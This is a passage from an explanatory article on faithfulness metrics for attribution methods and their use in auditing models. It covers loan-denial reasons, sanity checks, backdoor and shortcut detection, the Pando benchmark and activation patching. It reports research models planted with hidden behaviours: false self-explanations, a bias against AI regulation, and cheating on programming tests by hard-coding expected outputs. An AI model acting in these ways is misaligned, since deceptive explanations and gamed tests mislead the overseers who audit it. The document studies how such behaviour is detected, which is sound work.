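| Sufficiency, top feature | 1.0 | 0.3 | Integrated Gradients |
| Comprehensiveness, top two features | 0.3 | 1.0 | Integrated Gradients |
| Sufficiency, top two features | 0 | 0.3 | Gradient |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.17 | Gradient |
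| Infidelity, all seven combinations of removals | 0.29 | 0.14 | Integrated Gradients |

Using the top two features instead of one reverses both verdicts. Infidelity can also go either way, depending on which removals the auditor includes.

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores rank-non-equivalent if they rank the same two explanations of some output in opposite orders. They prove that every pair of the three scores (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) is rank-non-equivalent, using a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with those values has an infidelity of zero, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. A second attribution, which ranks features 2 and 3 highest, has the best sufficiency, and a third, which ranks features 3 and 4 highest, has the best comprehensiveness.

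The proof shows only that such reversals are possible, but experiments suggest that they are common. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier tests in which the method ranked highest by one score was often ranked lowest by another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of attribution methods, finds that scores with similar mechanisms agree more, and warns that using only a few scores can therefore bias a comparison.

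Researchers have also tried to test the scores themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a measure called diagnosticity:

diagnosticity of F = P( F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

This test of a faithfulness score requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known, and the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. The test can expose a useless score, but a score that correctly ranks random explanations lower may still not help to choose between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, since neither is random.

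### Three choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices, which together make up a faithfulness specification. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the analyst runs the model. The assessment determines which responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the results into one number, usually an average but sometimes a correlation:

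faithfulness = aggregate, over altered inputs x′, of assessment( s(x), s(x′) )

They rebuild eight published scores in this form. Comprehensiveness and area over the perturbation curve both rise when removing features lowers the output, but the first removes one set of features and the second averages over sets of increasing size. A third score, prediction gap on important features, rises when the output changes in either direction. Removing a feature that held the output down would raise the output, and so improve an explanation's rating on the third score and worsen it on the other two.

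Faithfulness is not a fully specified requirement. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of attribution scores does not amount to a definite claim about that behaviour. It might mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to support the output, or that the output will change by particular amounts when the features are changed. Each faithfulness score tests a different claim, so more careful measurement won't reveal which score is correct. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim to test.

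This conclusion depends partly on how Shanklin and colleagues set up the comparison. Their framework admits only scores that use the model's outputs at the original and altered inputs, so every score in it shares a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation rejects that standard, and none of the eight scores would satisfy them. Shanklin and colleagues claim this conclusion only for the kind of score they studied.

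### Reasons for refusing a loan

Adverse action notices are an example of how a use can determine these choices. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, or say that the applicant has a right to them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

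The interpretation doesn't require any one method of selecting reasons. It gives two examples: comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The bureau changed other parts of the regulation in 2026 but kept the duty to give accurate reasons. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the new rule no longer recognises claims based on a lending practice's discriminatory effects alone.

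Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method at the bank Wells Fargo. They compare the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and use Shapley values to divide the gap in predicted risk among the factors:

s(applicant) − s(reference) = sum of the factors' contributions

Here s is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. The factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices with a fixed number k of reasons, this is the same as choosing the notice N with the highest value of

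correlation over groups D of ( s(x) − s(x with D taken from the reference), |N ∩ D| / k )

D is a random group of factors, drawn with weights from the Shapley formula, and |N ∩ D| / k is the share of the notice's factors that are in D. A notice scores well if risk falls further when D contains more of the factors the notice lists.

The lending setting helps in choosing a reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, which favours comparing the application with the standard for approval. One of the bureau's two examples uses applicants near that standard. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, which favours a reference near the standard over one far above it. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

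Even among references near the pass mark, the choice of reference can change which feature contributes most. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average. The applicant and the model were the same in both cases, and the law seems to allow either comparison.

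It is also unsettled how attributions should treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high credit use, which together raise the log-odds by 4 but have no effect separately. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

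Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also give opposite rankings for this applicant. Correcting delinquency and credit history together lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries, so comprehensiveness ranks the first pair higher. On their own, however, delinquency and inquiries account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5, while delinquency and a short history account for only 3, so sufficiency ranks the second pair, from the notice based on Shapley values, higher.

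The aim of helping applicants find errors is a reason to rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. But that rule fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Low oversight and missing logs overlap in this way in the toy model. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases, and they leave justifying the assessment and aggregation to future work. So even detailed regulations and a known purpose narrow the choice of score without determining it.

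### Scores that reward keeping more words

A score can also measure something other than what its designers intended. Deleting words outright can leave broken text, so some scores for language models use softer changes. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, and otherwise replace the vector that represents it with zeros. One of them is a soft version of sufficiency:

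soft sufficiency = max(0, d₀ − d) / d₀

d measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the text changes, and d₀ is that distance when every word is zeroed. Higher scores are better in this version.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this kind of faithfulness test rewards methods for giving high attribution scores in general, because higher scores keep more words in the text. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random attributions got a faithfulness score of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, but the random attributions kept 80 words on average while Integrated Gradients kept 18.

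Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each of the m attribution scores sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Setting α = ½ changes them to 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6 and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

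After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the main models, but they still beat several real methods on comprehensiveness. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, they averaged 0.377 and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.366. Either those methods are poor at finding the words that matter or the score is a poor measure of how well they find them, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

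The best method also depends on which corrected score is used. Grad-ELLM, a new method by Huang and Chan, had the best average comprehensiveness, but no method clearly led on sufficiency. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by using the same scores to choose how many of the model's layers it should combine, while most of its competitors ran on default settings.

### Inputs unlike the training data

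Huang and Chan acknowledge that keeping the same number of words does not make the altered text natural. If a model was not trained on text with zeroed words, its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because a particular word is missing. Every score computed by removing features has this problem.

One solution is to make missing words familiar. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes models on text in which a special mask token hides some of the words, then checks statistically that masked inputs no longer count as unusual. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use masking from the start of training in Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They also make the requirement part of their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given family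 of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

1. **Agreement.** For every intervention in the family, the change in output that the scores predict is within ξ of the actual change.
2. **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

The toy model is a formula, so only agreement matters, not validity. The gradient gives exact scores for removing one feature at a time, and Integrated Gradients gives exact scores for removing all three together, but neither method is exact for both.

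No attribution has a low error on every combination of removals. Let a and b be the scores for low oversight and missing logs. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, so the errors are |a| and |b|. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the error is |1 − a − b|. These three errors add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ⅓ or more. The auditor therefore has to accept a large tolerance or choose a smaller family of interventions.

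An attribution method can also predict the size of an effect without predicting its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 sparse autoencoder latents, then steered the model by changing each latent's strength and measured the effect. In the tests with a linear classifier, SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.256 with the importance of the latents under steering, but about zero with the direction of the effect. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. An auditor could not have relied on SHAP to learn whether a latent made a violation more or less likely, even though SHAP passed the test of importance.

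Training on masked text leaves some ambiguity about what a missing word means, because a model that fills gaps well can often infer the hidden word from the others. If a prompt mentions weak oversight twice, masking one mention might change the output very little, even though the model would respond strongly to a prompt that described normal oversight. Masking is therefore closer to conditional absence, where the remaining features carry information about the missing one.

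Auditors also rarely choose how a developer trains a model, but they can choose more natural interventions. For example, they can replace a sentence about weak oversight with an equally ordinary one about normal oversight. The new prompt probably resembles those the model was trained on. The replacement also specifies what the original sentence is being compared with, which a mask does not.

### What a faithfulness score can settle

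On a sceptical reading, these scores replace one disagreement with another, because they conflict over which of the two attributions is more faithful. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several scores and reporting where they disagree, which is honest but does not tell the auditor which attribution to believe. The scores also allow a new kind of selective reporting, since someone free to choose from the toy model's table could make either attribution look better.

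When an auditor states a precise claim about dependence, one faithfulness score is the right one for testing it. For example, to test whether normal oversight alone would have lowered the agent's score, the auditor needs comprehensiveness for that one feature, which is the same measurement as occlusion. Sufficiency is irrelevant here because it measures something else.

But once the auditor has run that test, the attribution is no longer needed, because the measurement that would pick the better attribution also answers the question directly. If a claim is vague, such as that oversight "mattered most", no score can settle it until someone decides what the words mean. The loan example shows that this decision can be hard even for reasonable people who know the purpose of the explanation.

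Faithfulness scores are more useful when direct tests are too slow to run on every case. Huang and Chan timed a method that zeroes each word in turn at about 45 seconds per film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and plain gradients at 0.63 seconds. For 10,000 reviews, that is about 126 hours against less than two. An auditor could run the slow test on a random sample of 200 cases in about two and a half hours, count how often gradients led to the right answer to the chosen question, and then use gradients on the rest. The sample would also provide the error rates needed to weigh a flag as evidence, though only for cases like those in the sample.

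## Tests where the correct attribution is known

The argument against attributions depends on its third premise, that an auditor cannot tell which of two conflicting attributions is right. Researchers can test this premise directly by training one model to rely on a chosen feature and another to ignore it, then counting how often a method flags the feature in each. The resulting rates can replace the invented 0.8 and 0.3 for method A in the likelihood calculation. The same tests can also reveal cases where several methods agree but are all wrong.

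Researchers running such tests have to confirm that the model learned what they planted. The rates apply to a real audit only if the audited model resembles the test models.

### Replacing the model with a random one

An earlier test takes less work and needs no planted answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each method's maps before and after. If a map hardly changes when the network loses everything it learned, it cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

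Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input. Rankings by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop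 for Integrated Gradients when only the last layer was randomised.

Someone who judged these maps by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network that had learned nothing. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper has criticised researchers for sometimes declaring a new attribution method a success after only inspecting its maps. A map can look convincing because it highlights the object a person would pick out, which an edge detector can also do.

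Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. An image of a single handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight, so the maps for a trained and a random network can look alike even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks with a known answer. In one, each image combined a digit with a drawn shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different. The evidence is a set of example maps, also judged by eye, but it suggests that the method does respond to the model.

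Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise passes the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Noise has no covariance with anything, so the factor is close to zero, and a method that printed random numbers would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may have helped them pass.

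Randomising a network's upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the patch blank before and after randomisation. Binder and his co-authors found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on randomisation tests but clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in a faithfulness test that blurred parts of the image.

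The randomisation test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but it can still warn an auditor about a particular use. If a method gives the same map whether or not the model has learned anything, the map has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that task, meaning it provides no evidence about whether the model has learned. The same method may still be informative on another task.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

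Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They added a meaningless signal to the training images of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the network had assigned to other classes, and added it:

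spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the class with the signal

A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

They then gave both kinds of network images with a tag and compared the attribution maps with a map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, unrelated images score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 is a close match.

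| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods seem to work if we look only at the networks that rely on the tag. On hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients also distinguishes these networks fairly well from the normal ones. On dog images, gradients matched the tag slightly better in the networks that did not rely on it. Some of the attribution to the tag in these networks may be correct, because a spurious score below 0.1 means only that the tag rarely moves an image into another class. The tag could still shift the output a little.

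Every method struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. This may be because a heat map shows only where the scores are high, and a blurred background covers the same area as a sharp one.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the one with a shortcut, with or without a warning. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the classifier with the shortcut. Its median rating fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names.

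Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user has images containing it and explains the right output class. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

An auditor who does not know what to look for could instead check whether a model's maps are unusual. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and 24 classifiers with some anomaly. For a map z from the suspect model, they calculated

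anomaly score = average distance from z to the normal maps / average distance between normal maps

A method detects a model if the model's average score over 50 ordinary images is higher than that of every normal model. The methods detected nearly all the models whose anomaly also lowered their ordinary accuracy, but an auditor would notice those anyway. They did much worse on subtler anomalies:

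| Anomaly | Models | Guided backpropagation detected | Integrated Gradients detected | Grad-CAM detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: a trigger in the image causes a wrong answer | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Shortcut: the class number printed on some training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

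Integrated Gradients detected all four models with a shortcut, even though the test used no information about the shortcut and no images selected to contain it. It missed five of the six backdoors. The best method depends on the anomaly, which the auditor does not know in advance. Auditors will also rarely have a dozen normal versions of the model for comparison.

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether anomaly scores identify the images on which a model misbehaves. For backdoors, the attribution methods gave an image with the trigger a higher score than one without it at least 94% of the time. For missing classes, the figure ranged from 40% to 81%, where 50% is chance. Attributions can therefore reliably reveal a trigger in an image but fail to reveal the backdoor on ordinary images. However, an auditor who already has an image with the trigger can run the model and see the wrong answer.

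In a 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues compared the maps of 16 attribution methods with a correct map that was 1 on a backdoor trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually came closer to the correct map than an edge detector did, but all except one were nearly always further from it than a blank map. A map can do worse than a blank one on this measure and still show the trigger clearly. If the trigger covers 1% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.01, while a map that scores the trigger at 1 and everything else at 0.02 has an average error of about 0.02.

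Denain and Steinhardt recommend pairing regular audits with "counterauditing", which means planting faulty models to see whether an audit catches them. Test models may not resemble the model under audit, and an auditor could reduce this problem by planting a flaw in a copy of that model.

### A password in a long prompt

Prompts for language models can run to thousands of words, most of them irrelevant to any one answer. In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adapted a test known as the needle in a haystack. They hid a sentence giving an invented password inside a long passage on other subjects, and asked the model for the password at the end. After checking that the answer was right, they scored every token of the prompt and calculated

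hit ratio = scores of the system instructions, hidden sentence and question / scores of all tokens

A perfect method would have a hit ratio of 100%. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Prompt length in tokens | Equal score for every token | Gradient times input | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 13.6% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% | 27.8% |
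| 5,000 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

AT2 combines the model's attention weights using learned coefficients and was the best existing method in this test at 10,000 tokens. ABO, the researchers' own method, searches for the extra attention to each token that would make the answer more likely. At 10,000 tokens, every existing method assigned more than 90% of its total score to the irrelevant passage, while ABO assigned it about 85%.

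The study's main model, Llama-2-7B, was already old by 2025, and the researchers tested it only up to 4,000 tokens. The figures for 10,000 tokens come from Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers also assumed that the irrelevant passage had no influence on the answer, without deleting parts of it to measure the effect. A long passage draws some of the model's attention away from the password, so it could lower the probability of the right answer without changing the answer itself. Some of the score assigned to the passage and counted as error may therefore be correct.

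The hit ratio also falls as prompts get longer simply because they contain more irrelevant tokens. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, only about 72 are relevant. If each of those scored eight times as much as an average irrelevant token, the irrelevant ones would still receive about 94% of the total. AT2 came close to this ratio at 10,000 tokens, where its average relevant token scored about eight times as much as the average irrelevant one, compared with about three times at 1,000. By this measure, the relevant text stood out more in the longer prompt. These averages do not show how many irrelevant tokens outscored the password, which matters more to an auditor who reads only the highest-scoring tokens.

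Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rankings are useful despite the low hit ratios. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked questions about what was left. With 90% of the tokens deleted, the model Qwen3-14B answered 56% of the questions correctly when the scores came from AT2, 41% when they came from gradients, and 3.6% when every token had the same score.

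### Hidden decision rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted whole decision rules in language models. Each rule is a decision tree that uses up to four of ten named fields to give a yes or no answer. In one scenario, the model decides whether a request violates a policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, whether logging is on and an estimate of risk. The other two scenarios concern buying a car and choosing a film.

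The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, tree depth from one to four, and type of explanation, for a total of 720. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new cases. To confirm which fields mattered, they changed each field 10,000 times with the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time. Unlike the password test, this check measures influence directly.

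The three types of explanation address a weakness in many tests of auditing tools. If a model will explain its rule when asked, an auditor with a tool may succeed just by asking. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to give a true reason after each answer, a third to give a false reason based on fields that the rule does not use, and a third to give no reason. They also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

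best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the model's answer to a new case. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about that answer for someone who already has the examples and any explanation. If the explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A tool can add 5 percentage points only if I is at least 0.005.

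The auditor in these tests was itself a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those cases, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other cases. Accuracy is the share of those cases where the rule matched the model's answer. The researchers also compared the fields in the written rule with the fields that really mattered:

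precision = relevant fields named / all fields named

recall = relevant fields named / all relevant fields

field F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gradient method computes the gradient of the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, then scores each field by summing the gradient's size over the field's tokens. Relevance patching does the same but modifies the backward pass with LRP-style rules.

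| Extra information for the auditor | Accuracy, no explanation | Field F1, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
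| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

Reading the explanations worked best when they were true, but was worse than having no extra information when they were false. With false explanations, only the two attribution methods clearly helped. The gains in accuracy are small. When the model gives no explanation, the 90% confidence interval for relevance patching does not overlap the interval for no tool, but the interval for gradients does. The evidence that gradients help is that they did better than using no tool in all three conditions.

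Attributions helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. A tree of depth four uses only four fields but has 15 branching points, each with its own threshold or value, and ten examples are too few to determine them all. At that depth, relevance patching raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. With three examples instead of ten, its lead in accuracy was larger, at about 10 points for models that gave false explanations or none.

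Better use of the examples can help almost as much as explanations. A simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote reached 77.1% without explanations, close to the gradient result. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is a decision tree. Its field F1 was 68.0%, lower than that of either attribution method.

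These results allow a rough estimate of the error rates missing from the argument about conflicting attributions. For trees that use three of the ten fields, in models without explanations, the auditor with relevance patching named 61% of the relevant fields. Its precision of 86% implies that it named about 4% of the irrelevant ones, so a relevant field was about 14 times as likely to be named as an irrelevant one. Without any tool, the auditor named 39% of the relevant fields and about 13% of the irrelevant ones, a ratio of 3. Both ratios describe the auditor's conclusions, which draw on the ten examples as well as the scores, and are based on averages over many models.

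### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues then examined the scores themselves. For the five car-purchase fields that take one of two values, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores three facts could explain. They started with which field it was, then added its value, and then whether it belonged to the rule:

share explained = 1 − variation left unexplained / total variation

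| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Latents selected by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. Its scores depend mostly on which field they describe. A field might therefore score highly in every model whether or not the rule uses it, and such a score would not be evidence that a model relies on the field. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents had a related problem. In a model deciding about a BMW, latents for BMWs and car prices are active because the prompt mentions them, so the auditor cannot tell from their activity whether the decision depends on them.

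Gradients are also subject to such effects. Across all ten fields, the price had an average gradient score of 45.6 in models that ignored it, while the colour averaged 25.8 in models that used it. An auditor ranking one model's fields by gradient could easily place an irrelevant price above a relevant colour. With relevance patching, the highest average for an irrelevant field was 7.3 and the lowest for a relevant one was 7.7, so a single ranking can be used for all the fields.

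An auditor could correct for this by comparing each field's score with its usual value. When the researchers compared the same field across models, its gradient score was higher in the model that used it about 85% of the time, and its relevance-patching score was higher about 90% of the time. The latents did no better than chance. But to make this comparison, the auditor needs other models where they know whether the field matters, like the normal classifiers in Denain and Steinhardt's test.

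The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the auditor. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, including many that used latents, attention weights or other internal signals. The best version still relied on relevance patching. It was 80.6% accurate on the two scenarios the agent had not worked on, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching in the original design.

*Pando* is an easy setting in several ways. All the models are fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The fields have names, the relevant ones are always among the ten in the prompt, and each model learned its rule through narrow fine-tuning. In a real audit, the feature that matters might be a tone, an implication or a combination of remarks, with no label to attach a score to. *Pando* is harder than a real audit in that the auditor could not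 choose its ten cases, whereas a real investigator usually could.

The benchmark answers only part of the third premise. It shows that a single attribution can provide evidence, and that planted rules can show which method provides more. It does not measure how often gradients and relevance patching rank a model's fields differently. To judge how much to believe when the two methods conflict about one decision, an auditor would need a count of how often both are wrong about the same decision.

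### From a useful signal to a better audit

An auditor can reach the wrong answer even when the attribution tool identifies the right features. In one *Pando* example, the correct rule depended on a car's drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and those three fields had the highest relevance-patching scores. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used the drivetrain and colour but left out the horsepower. It had been told to start with a simple rule and add conditions only if needed, and the simple rule fitted most of the examples. Its rule was 75% accurate on new cases.

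Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and measured it in full investigations. Their 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if one was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model in each of 13 configurations (chat alone, and chat plus each of 12 tools). None of the tools provided input attributions, so the results do not show whether attributions would have helped.

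| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion, which makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, can bring out hidden behaviour. The investigator agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and the plain version of the tool gave no improvement over chat. Another version, in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once, had a success rate of 58.0%.

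Other tools misled investigators. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. A high attribution score for an irrelevant sentence could plausibly waste an investigator's time in the same way.

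Investigators also failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder tool found latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In a different case, the same tool helped the agent find a model's bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it could base its questions on latents about AI governance and regulation.

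The results also depended on how the developers had trained the model. Tools that use internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, investigators' success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. A tool's results on one set of models with planted behaviours may therefore not hold on another, even when the behaviours are the same.

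The two benchmarks also gave their auditors very different amounts of help. In *Pando*, the auditor automatically received a score for each of ten fields, along with a note that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. Sheshadri's agents had to decide when to use a tool, what to use it on and what its output meant. A fair test of attributions in open-ended audits would give investigators the scores for some models and not for others, then compare how many hidden behaviours they found with and without the scores.

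## Activation patching: measuring the effect of replacing an internal state

An auditor who doubts an attribution score can change the prompt, run the model again and see what happens to the output. Activation patching makes a similar test inside the network. A researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces one of its activations with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes.

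### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method with a model that completes sentences about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that match except in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose a number to measure, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".
3. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
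4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
5. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

The overwritten activation might come from an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or from an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. It might also come from the residual stream, the running total to which all these components add their outputs.

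Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect as

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Here a is the activation in the Colosseum run, a + δ is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run, and M is the measured output as a function of that one activation. Suppose a researcher patches the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" minus logit for "Rome" |
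|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 4 |
| Colosseum prompt | −4 |
| Colosseum prompt with the MLP output from the Eiffel Tower run | −1 |

The effect is −1 − (−4) = 3. Researchers often divide it by the whole gap between the two prompts, which here is 8:

normalised effect = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched) = 3/8, or about 0.38

"Rome" still scores higher, but replacing this one activation closed over a third of the gap. Repeating the last step for every layer and token position maps where the difference between the two prompts affects the answer.

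### What a patching result asserts

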